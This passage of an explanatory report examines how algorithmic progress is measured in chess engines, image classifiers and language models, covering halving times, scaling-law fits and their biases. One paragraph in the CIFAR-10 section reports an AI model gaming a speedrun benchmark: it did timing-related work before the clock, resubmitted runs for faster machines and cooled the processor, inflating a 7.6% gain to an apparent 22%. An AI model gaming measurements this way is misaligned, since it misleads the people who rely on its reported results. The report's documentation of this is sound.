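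Testers have kept progress visible partly by choosing openings that are less likely to lead to draws. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, gained up to 44 over version 18. With unbalanced openings, the first two doublings were each worth 38 to 62 points to Stockfish 14, so a gain of 46 points corresponds to a speedup of between 1.7 and 2.3. The gains in the release notes are maximums, so a typical user probably gets less. Draws remain the usual result even with varied opponents. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that Stockfish 18 drew 62% of 27,000 games.

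### Computation that happens before the game

Until 2020, people wrote Stockfish's evaluation function by hand, as rules about material, king safety and so on. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network known as NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program adjusts its previous calculation instead of repeating it. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 points.

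The change produced the largest gain between any two recent versions. In a tournament of fast games from unbalanced openings, Stockfish gained 32 points from version 10 to version 11 and 174 from version 11 to version 12. Hippke's 32-fold speedup from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 includes this gain.

Adding a neural network to Stockfish also made positions searched per second a less reliable measure of computation. An engine with a network searches fewer positions per second but evaluates each one better. On one type of processor, the last version without a network searched 2.3 million positions per second, and the 2023 version with one searched about 1.3 million. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page therefore warns that a difference in this rate between versions does not indicate their relative strength. Testers can still use positions per second to compare two computers if both run the same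 version.

The network's knowledge comes from computation done in advance. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger network that runs best on graphics processors. They trained Stockfish 18's on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish 19's on hundreds of billions. The developers also use computers to help choose which changes to keep, and by 2023 they could test new ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores.

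Matches with unequal time count only the computation during the game, so all of this earlier work shows up as algorithmic progress. Christiano anticipated this problem and asked experimenters to leave out learned heuristics, opening books and endgame tables if producing them took more computation than the old engine's makers could have used, because including them could greatly overstate the returns to human research. NNUE, for example, depends on calculations that nobody could have run in 1997.

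Whether to count the computation used in training depends on how many games it is spread over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a network takes as much computation as playing a million games. If the engine's users play a billion games between them, training adds 0.1% to the computation per game, and someone who only wants to analyse games can ignore it. If the network is used only for a match of 100 games, training adds 10,000 games' worth of computation to each one, and the new engine uses far more computation than the old.

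A neural engine designed for modern processors could also lose much of its advantage on old ones. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, and that the oldest machines might not be able to run Leela's network. Christiano's design allows for this by letting the tester use whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny computer, even if a different engine wins today's tournaments.

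## The accuracy target in image classification

Researchers train an image classifier by running labelled pictures through a neural network many times and adjusting the network after each batch. To measure an algorithmic speedup, they pick an accuracy that an early network reached and track how much training compute later networks need to match it.

The usual reference problem is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among its five best guesses. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hernandez and Brown used as their baseline, gets about 63% top-1 accuracy. Their copy of it got 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which they used as their target.

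### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures, times the number of passes through the collection. AlexNet takes 0.77 billion FLOP to classify a picture and about twice that to learn from it, for a total of about 2.3 billion per picture. With 1.28 million pictures and 90 passes, its training took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, takes 0.39 billion FLOP to classify a picture and reached the target after four passes, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The 44-fold speedup is the ratio of the two totals, with a factor of about 22 from fewer passes and a factor of two from less work per picture.

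Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.8 times as much. Such differences cancel out if one researcher counts both networks' compute the same way, but taking AlexNet's total from one paper and EfficientNet's from the other would give a 78-fold speedup.

Hernandez and Brown also list the compute that other networks needed to reach the target. The last two columns below show the speedup and halving time with each network as the baseline and EfficientNet-b0 as the end point, counting in whole calendar years.

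| Baseline | Passes needed | Compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Speedup by 2019 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 266 | 44 | 15 months |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 368 | 61 | 10 months |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 61 | 10 | 18 months |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 8 | 119 | 20 | 11 months |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 24 | 4 | 12 months |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 13 | 2.2 | 22 months |

VGG-11 and ResNet-50 are poor baselines because it was already possible to reach the target with less compute when they came out. Each of the other four models needed the least compute when it appeared, but the halving time still ranges from 12 to 22 months depending on which one is the baseline. The two from 2017 give the extremes, with MobileNet the shortest and ShuffleNet the longest, because ShuffleNet nearly halved the required compute within months of MobileNet's release.

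### A wasteful first model and untuned successors

The first network to reach an accuracy usually does so at the end of its training, when each further pass over the training data adds little, as with AlexNet's last 28 passes. Later networks achieve much higher final accuracies, so they reach AlexNet's level early, while their accuracy is still rising quickly, which makes the speedup look larger. The same thing happens whenever the target is the baseline network's final score.

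Later networks are also at a disadvantage because their designers tuned them for the best final accuracy, and only AlexNet's makers had optimised for AlexNet's level. With the standard training recipe, many later networks reached the target on the 31st pass, just after the recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) tenfold. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate gradually instead, the measured speedups often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the target made it 2.1 times as efficient.

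EfficientNet's result also depended on an adjustment of this kind. Its makers reran it with one warm-up pass, during which the learning rate starts low, instead of the usual five. It then needed only four training passes in total, so small changes matter a great deal. If it had needed six, the speedup would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The 44-fold figure therefore reflects particular training recipes as well as the networks.

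A fixed accuracy target also leaves out the progress that first made it reachable. Hernandez and Brown think that earlier methods would have needed vastly more compute to match AlexNet, and that the factor of 44 may therefore greatly understate progress in the field. They give no measured figure because training the older systems to that accuracy would have taken too much compute.

### Higher accuracy, translation and games

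To check how much the target matters, Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise at the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, and made rough estimates for other tasks:

| Task and target | Speedup | Period | Reported halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's level | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's level | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation, level of a 2014 system | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
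| English–French translation, level of a 2016 system | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero's level | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game), OpenAI Five's level | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

They were surprised that the first two halving times were so close. The second, 17 months, doesn't match the speedup in the same row. A tenfold speedup in four years is a halving every 14 months, while a 17-month halving time would give a speedup of about seven. With either figure, the rate hardly changed between the two targets.

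The halving time changed far more between tasks. In translation, the newer system for both targets was a version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the halving times were six and four months. The game results come from single research groups improving their own systems. Part of the Dota speedup also came from training from scratch on the final version of the game, whereas the original system had to keep adapting to updates. Compounding Dota's 25-day halving time into a yearly rate would be as misleading as the GPT-5 example. Later researchers applied the same approach to language models.

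### Fitting a model to all the classifiers at once

Erdil and Besiroglu avoid choosing an accuracy target by fitting a formula to published results. In the formula, accuracy is the product of two factors between 0 and 1, one that rises with training compute and one that rises with the number of training images. Both factors can also rise with the calendar year, to represent better algorithms. If a year of progress raises the compute factor as much as multiplying compute by 2.7 would, then algorithms improved 2.7-fold that year.

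Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or a factor of 1.4 to 10 per year. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two estimates are compatible, although people often quote them as conflicting. Better algorithms reduced the number of images needed by only a small estimated amount, which could be zero.

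The formula also gives a halving time for any fixed target:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving time is sensitive to the accuracy target almost only at high accuracies. The data factor sets a ceiling on accuracy, however much compute a developer uses. With ImageNet's own pictures, the fitted ceiling is about 86% for the methods of 2012 and 88% for those of 2022. Near the ceiling, the compute that older methods need grows without limit, so a tiny improvement in the ceiling looks like a very large speedup. The halving time of 0.7 months at 88% therefore reflects the shape of the formula at the edge of its data. Between AlexNet's accuracy and ResNet-50's (about 76%), the halving time barely changes, which agrees with what Hernandez and Brown found.

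This undermines one of Erdil and Besiroglu's two explanations for why their halving time is shorter than 16 months, which is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. In their own table, a target of 60% still gives a halving time of 7.7 months. Their other explanation is that re-implementing an old network, as Hernandez and Brown did, lets it benefit from newer software libraries. But a faster library performs much the same operations in less time, so it should hardly affect a FLOP count.

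Two differences in method may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed by automated search, which rules out EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold speedup. Their halving time is also proportional to the estimated effect of compute, so underestimating that effect would make progress look faster than it was. The effect is hard to estimate because the networks in their data differ in many ways besides size. Forecasters nevertheless adopted the nine-month figure. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses it as the historical rate, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

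The result also depends on the baseline. By their estimate, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large later network, but 30% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the same network. Developers relied more on extra compute in later years.

### Timed records on small pictures

Contests hold the target fixed and often the machine as well. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes DAWNBench, a Stanford contest for the fastest and cheapest training to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet and 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. On ImageNet, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP count for the same accuracy had fallen only about tenfold in four years. The drop in cost also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each processor.

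The CIFAR-10 contest continued informally after DAWNBench ended. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reached the accuracy in its title on one A100 graphics processor, along with 95% in 10.4 seconds and 96% in 46.3 seconds. The last two points of accuracy cost 20 times as much compute as the first 94. Jordan's software page, *cifar10-airbench*, lists later records:

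| Target | 2024 paper | Later record | Speedup in FLOP | Speedup in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3.29 s | 2.59 s | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 96% | 46.3 s | 27.3 s | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Measured in FLOP, the same project made almost twice as much progress at the higher target as at the lower one. The choice of baseline matters even more. The standard training that most CIFAR-10 studies use takes seven minutes to reach 96%, so the newer record is a 15-fold speedup over it.

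Whether a benchmark measures elapsed time or total processor time also changes the baseline. The last DAWNBench winner took 10 seconds on eight processors, equivalent to about 32 seconds on one A100. It was a modified version of a program that needed only about 10.4 seconds on one A100, because the contest rewarded elapsed time and ignored how many processors an entrant used. The 2024 record is a tenfold speedup over the winner but a threefold speedup over the program it was based on.

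Some of these gains are hard to call algorithmic. Jordan got the final 14% cut in time by compiling the code, which left the mathematics unchanged. The program also classifies six shifted or mirrored versions of each test picture and averages the results. Without this step it reaches only 93.2% accuracy, so it saves some training time by doing extra work each time someone uses the network.

Jordan's tests also show that a technique's measured speedup depends on which other techniques are already in use. One way of setting the network's starting values cut the passes needed from 21 to 18 when added to an early version. Removing it from the final version raised the passes from 9.9 to 12.8. It saved about three passes in both cases, but the speedup was 1.17 in the first and 1.29 in the second.

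By 2026 the record was 1.98 seconds, and the research group Fulcrum had AI models try to beat it. Its account, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes an apparent 22% cut by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But some of the changes only affected the measurement. The model prepared batches of pictures before the clock started, resubmitted programs in the hope of landing on a faster machine, and let the processor cool for a minute before a run. Without these tricks, its best program took 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. That gain came mainly from starting with smaller copies of the pictures, a method already common in ImageNet contests. After years of competition, real gains on this problem are so small that timing tricks can exceed them.

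### Contests that change only the training algorithm

CIFAR-10 record-setters may redesign the network, but the AlgoPerf contest fixes the networks, data and hardware and lets entrants change only the training algorithm, mainly the rule for adjusting the network after each batch. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first round trained about 28% faster than a carefully tuned baseline, averaged over eight tasks. Among entries that had to work without user tuning, the winner was about 8% faster than its baseline.

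These gains are far smaller than 44-fold, but they measure something else. Hernandez and Brown compare networks seven years apart and attribute most of their speedup to better network designs, which AlgoPerf does not allow. AlgoPerf compares new algorithms with the best-tuned version of a current one, so its percentages do not cover a set period and cannot be converted to a yearly rate. AlgoPerf also limits or times the search for good settings, whereas the FLOP count for EfficientNet leaves out the automated search that designed it.

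The 28% average hides large differences between two ImageNet tasks. On a vision transformer, the winning entry reached the target in less than half the baseline's time. On ResNet-50, it failed to reach the target reliably, as did every other entry but one. When computing the average, Kasimbeg and colleagues counted such failures as finishing at the time limit, the same convention that made solver speedups depend on the limit.

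In the second round, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, none of the 13 entries reached the ResNet-50 target of 77.4% top-1 accuracy. The researchers then rescored the entries with an error rate 10% higher allowed, which lowers the target to 75.2%. Six entries reached it. The table shows the share of the allowed time that three of them needed:

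| Training algorithm | Vision transformer, 77.3% | Vision transformer, 75.0% | ResNet-50, 77.4% | ResNet-50, 75.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 75% | 51% | not reached | 45% |
| Muon | 80% | 48% | not reached | 40% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 88% | 27% | not reached | 11% |

On the vision transformer, NAdamW is the fastest of the three at the original target and Schedule-Free AdamW is the slowest. At a target 2.3 points lower, Schedule-Free AdamW is nearly twice as fast as NAdamW. Across all nine tasks in this round, relaxing the targets by 10% moved one entry from twelfth place to second. A contest with a single target per task can therefore show reliably that training got faster at that target, but which algorithm is credited with the speedup can depend on the target chosen.

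## Estimating progress in language models from published results

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token may be a whole word or part of one. Researchers test it on text outside its training data by recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity can serve as a performance target, as accuracy does for image classifiers.

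A scaling law is a curve that links the loss to the resources spent on training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the usual form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, and E is the loss that would remain however large they became. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the law also links loss to compute.

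### One equation for 231 models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their colleagues gathered perplexity scores for about 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, including 25 that they tested themselves. The scores were on Penn Treebank, an old collection of mostly newspaper text, or on WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles. For 231 of the models, they also knew the publication date, parameter count and training data size.

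They then added progress to the scaling law, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image classifiers:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

The new quantity t is the number of years since a reference date. The two terms shrink by fixed percentages each year, as if every model had more parameters and data than it used. The researchers left out E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They estimated A and B separately for each benchmark but used the same exponents and yearly rates for all three. They compared about 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit, and the version they chose had an R² of about 0.91.

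The halving time comes from comparing a year of progress with a doubling of resources. In the first version of the paper, β is 0.040 and b is 0.036, so doubling the training data lowers the data term by 2.7% and a year of progress lowers it by 3.5%. A year of progress equals 1.3 doublings of data, or one doubling every 9 months. The same calculation for parameters gives one doubling every 12 years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves about every 8.7 months. The published median, from repeated fits to resampled data, is 8.4 months.

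The split between data and parameters in this calculation is much less certain than the total. Neither yearly rate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and when one is higher in a resampled fit, the other tends to be lower. As with the image classifiers, the total also depends on the estimated effect of more resources. If doubling the data lowered the data term by twice as much as estimated, the data halving time would be 18 months instead of 9.

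### The two intervals and the 22,000-fold total

The abstracts of both versions of the paper give a halving time of about 8 months. The first version, from March 2024, gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives an interval of about 2 to 22 months, labeled 90% in the abstract and 95% in the main text. The earlier interval comes from the researchers' preferred equation alone. The later one pools the results of many equations, so it includes the uncertainty about which equation is right. The preferred equation's median also changed, from 8.4 months to 6.1, and the pooled median in the later version is 7.5.

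The first interval remains in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for gains of 2 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to doubling every 4.5 to 14.3 months, the unrounded form of the first interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a forecasting paper, also uses that interval, with a doubling time of 8.4 months.

Many writers quote the total instead, a 22,000-fold gain. It covers 2014 to 2023, although the data begin in 2012, because 2014 is the year of the earliest model in the collection whose training compute is known. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as covering ten years. Spreading it over ten years instead of nine lowers the yearly factor only from 3.0 to 2.7, but the total itself is very sensitive to the halving time:

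| Halving time | Source of the figure | Factor per year | Total, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Low end, NeurIPS version | 64 | 18 quadrillion |
| 5 months | Low end, first version | 5.3 | 3 million |
| 6.1 months | Preferred equation, NeurIPS version | 3.9 | 210,000 |
| 7.5 months | Pooled equations, NeurIPS version | 3.0 | 22,000 |
| 8.4 months | Preferred equation, first version | 2.7 | 7,400 |
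| 14 months | High end, first version | 1.8 | 210 |
| 22 months | High end, NeurIPS version | 1.5 | 30 |

Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates. They also note that no pair of models in their collection shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, so the total is an extrapolation. Its size depends partly on the scale of training, and Gundlach and colleagues later tested this effect by experiment.

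Even if algorithms improved 22,000-fold, they contributed less to progress than hardware and spending. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Using Shapley values, they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in perplexity to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms.

### Choices about the target and the data

The first version of the paper also contains a simpler estimate, closer to Hernandez and Brown's method. It looks for later models that matched the loss of three well-known ones and fits a line to the compute the later models used. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's loss, 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's, equivalent to gains of 1.7, 4.1 and 3.3 times a year. Ho and colleagues preferred the fitted equation partly because it does not depend on one target.

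The equation requires other choices, such as how to count training data. Some models train on the same text several times, and an analyst can count each token once or on every pass. Counting each token once gives the 8.4 months. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass and dropped the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes, the median fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9. When they kept those models and assumed one pass for each, the median was 9.1 months. They regard these results as broadly consistent, and the intervals overlap, but the medians of 3.5 and 9.1 months correspond to yearly factors of 10.8 and 2.5.

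### What perplexity on WikiText includes and omits

Two of the three benchmarks, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, share the same test text, so the whole estimate depends on how well models predict some Wikipedia articles and some old news text. Ho and colleagues chose the three because researchers had reported scores on them for many years, and few other tests have scores for models from 2012 through 2023.

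A model's score on Wikipedia articles depends on whether its training data contained similar text. Early models often trained only on the benchmark's own training portion, while later ones trained on large web collections that usually, but not always, included Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with The Pile, a collection that mixes Wikipedia with books, scientific papers and code. With the same amount of training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had a WikiText perplexity of 8.27 without these sources and 5.59 with them. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data is equivalent to almost four years of progress. They expect it to have affected only a few models, such as GPT-2, which was trained without Wikipedia.

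How text is split into tokens matters too. Switching from whole words to parts of words lowered one older model's perplexity by about 30%, and fixing oddities in WikiText's formatting lowered GPT-2's by about 10%. Models also predict better with longer contexts, meaning more preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly gain from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the gain from algorithms. Longer contexts are partly the result of better algorithms, so it is unclear how much of this gain to subtract.

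None of these effects seems large enough to overturn the finding of rapid progress. Adding a term for vocabulary size to the equation, for example, gave a halving time of 8.0 months, with an interval of 4.0 to 17.1. But several of the effects bias the estimate in the same direction, because researchers tended over time to adopt whatever produced better scores.

The estimate also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train models further to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems step by step. This further training has made models far more useful, but it is not meant to improve their predictions of Wikipedia text, so perplexity on WikiText does not measure its value. Ho and colleagues excluded it deliberately. Estimates that measure performance by test scores include some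 of these gains.

### Better algorithms in larger or smaller runs

The equation has no term for differences between developers, so it implies that two models from the same month use equally good algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can distort the result if the quality of a developer's algorithms is related to the size of its training runs.

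Suppose a model's score rises by one point each time its effective compute doubles. A small laboratory uses 1 unit of compute in the first year and 4 in the second, while a large one uses 4 and then 16. Everyone's algorithms become twice as good between the two years. An analyst sees the compute, the scores and the dates, but not the quality of the algorithms:

| Quality of the large laboratory's algorithms | Scores in year 1 (small, large) | Scores in year 2 (small, large) | Estimated value of a doubling | Estimated algorithmic progress |
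|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the small one's | 0, 2 | 3, 5 | 1 point | 2-fold (correct) |
| Twice as good | 0, 3 | 3, 6 | 1.5 points | none |
| Half as good | 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 0.5 points | 16-fold |

In the second row, the large laboratory uses four times as much compute as the small one and scores 3 points more, so the analyst concludes that each doubling of compute is worth 1.5 points. Both laboratories then double their compute twice and gain 3 points, so compute seems to explain the entire gain, leaving no sign of algorithmic progress. In the third row, a doubling seems to be worth only half a point, so compute explains 1 of the 3 points. The other 2 points look like algorithmic progress equivalent to four more doublings, or a 16-fold improvement.

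In general, the estimate is too low if better algorithms go into larger runs and too high if they go into smaller ones. Whitfill finds both plausible. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, but a company with much better algorithms might build the leading model from a modest amount of data and see no reason to spend more.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated models with the same dates and data sizes as those in the original collection and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, which nobody had measured for this collection.

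*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developer-specific techniques create differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed to reach the same capability, whereas improvements shared by all developers reduced that compute only 7.5-fold over the whole period studied. This supports Whitfill's premise that developers differ in their algorithms, but it does not show whether the larger runs used the better ones.

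Whitfill's only evidence about the direction of the bias is the exponent β. It is about 0.37 in experiments that change the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The fit would give such a low value if better algorithms were used in smaller runs. Because the rate of progress is b divided by β, Whitfill calculates as a first pass that the rate could be overstated by a factor of nine. A halving time of 8.4 months would then become more than six years, but Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

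One such reason is that Ho and colleagues' main model omits E. Their exponent describes how quickly the whole loss shrinks, while the experimental exponent describes only the loss above E. If E makes up nine-tenths of the loss, an exponent of 0.37 on the remaining tenth looks like 0.037 on the total. The yearly rate b would look smaller by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two, and therefore the halving time, would hardly change. Ho and colleagues also tried including E, and the exponents stayed about the same. But their fit put E at roughly zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text with near certainty. That test therefore cannot rule out this explanation, and the gap between the exponents is weak evidence for a ninefold bias.

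### Epoch AI's reassessment

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho accepted that his equation had wrongly assumed equal algorithms everywhere. He called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and wrote that relaxing such assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. He added that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it made little difference.

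Ho still believes that progress is fast, because several methods all point to several-fold gains each year. His best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is higher than the paper's factor of 3 partly because it covers all of training, including later stages that the paper excluded. The methods are not fully independent, since they all rely on published results, and companies choose how much compute to use in each run.

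Ho also questions where such large gains could come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply about a million-fold improvement between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suggests that a few innovations help more at larger scales, but he thinks most of the gains come from better training data.

### How much of the gain is better data

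The 2024 equation counts better data as algorithmic progress. If developers replace half their training text with more useful text and reach the same loss with fewer tokens, D falls and the fit shows an algorithmic gain. The fit attributes nearly all progress to data and almost none to parameters, as it would if the data had improved. But Ho considers this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the split.

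Some of the apparent reduction in compute comes from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. The same problem arises with chess engines that learn from positions a stronger program has already evaluated. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the 2024 estimate, so distillation cannot explain much of the 8-month figure, though it may explain part of the faster rates in later studies.

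Ho credits the argument that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data mainly to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and compares Qwen3 to a child coached intensively for one particular exam. Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence. The gains also seem to depend on the test, since Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure internet forum posts.

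Better data is a less convincing explanation for progress in perplexity than for progress in test scores. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that better data improves results on benchmarks and practical tasks but probably not perplexity. In the Pile experiment, the right data lowered perplexity a great deal, but the gain came from text that resembled the test. Training on mathematics problems written by experts would probably do little to improve a model's predictions of Wikipedia articles.

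Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did a version of this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses much more sophisticated filtering.

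Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so the study used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest compute budget, newer data cut the compute needed to match the 2019 recipe and data 12-fold over six years, or 1.51-fold a year. Newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. Upgrading both together cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

If the two gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 44-fold rather than 15-fold. Patel and Han conclude that the gains are mostly independent because adding separate effects for recipe and data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But they ran each combination only once, at a smaller budget, and effects that add in test scores need not multiply when measured in compute. A share such as "three-quarters from data" therefore depends on measuring the two gains separately.

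Estimates of progress also depend on the choice of benchmark. Training on The Pile had greatly lowered perplexity on WikiText, but models trained on it did much worse on the multiple-choice tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that the papers, legal opinions and patents in The Pile help little with questions written in ordinary English. If they had scored the models on WikiText, The Pile might have looked like one of the largest improvements of the period.

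The combined rate of 1.57 times a year is well below the 3 times a year from the 2024 paper. Patel and Han attribute the gap to their small training runs, their choice of recipes and the tests they used. They did not study synthetic data or data bought from experts. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Their experiment is good evidence that better data drove most of the measured gains in small models judged by these tests. It cannot show how much of the 2024 paper's 8-month halving time comes from data, because that estimate uses a different target and includes models trained with far more compute.

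## Training scale and the comparison algorithm in language models

The 22,000-fold estimate comes from an equation in which a year of progress saves the same share of compute in training runs of every size. But some improvements save a larger share in larger runs, and developers have trained with more compute almost every year. Part of the measured progress could therefore come from running existing algorithms with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with old and new designs and measuring how the gap between them changed with compute.

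### Gains that grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit from the old one. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of training compute instead of a single number. If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some loss and the new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale.

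Most estimates assume that f is constant. If f(C) = 3 everywhere, the new algorithm needs a third of the compute whether the old one uses 10¹⁵ FLOP or 10²⁵, so one measurement at any scale is enough to estimate f. Suppose instead that the improvement is scale-dependent, with f(C) equal to 1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 10 at 10²⁰ and 100 at 10²⁴. A university group testing the new algorithm at 10¹⁶ FLOP would find no benefit, while a company training at 10²⁴ would save 99% of its compute.

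Scaling laws show when this happens. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the loss follows L = E + K/Cˢ, where K is a constant and the exponent s sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. Setting the losses of two algorithms equal makes f(C) proportional to C raised to the power 1 − s(old)/s(new). So f is constant if the two exponents are the same, and it grows with C if the new algorithm's exponent is larger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this growing gain as a multiplier that increases with a model's total compute.

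### Removing one component at a time

Before 2017, researchers often built language models as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. The Transformer, published in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. It can process a whole passage at once during training, which makes good use of many processors, but a FLOP count does not reflect that advantage.

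Researchers have since changed many parts of the Transformer. To measure the effect of these changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern version with 3.6 million parameters, then swapped out one part at a time for an older alternative. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them could reach. That is a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

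| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting the network with the AdamW rule instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
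| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The gains from individual changes are smaller than the papers that proposed the changes usually report, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. Multiplying all the gains, including the step from LSTMs to the retro Transformer, predicts that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

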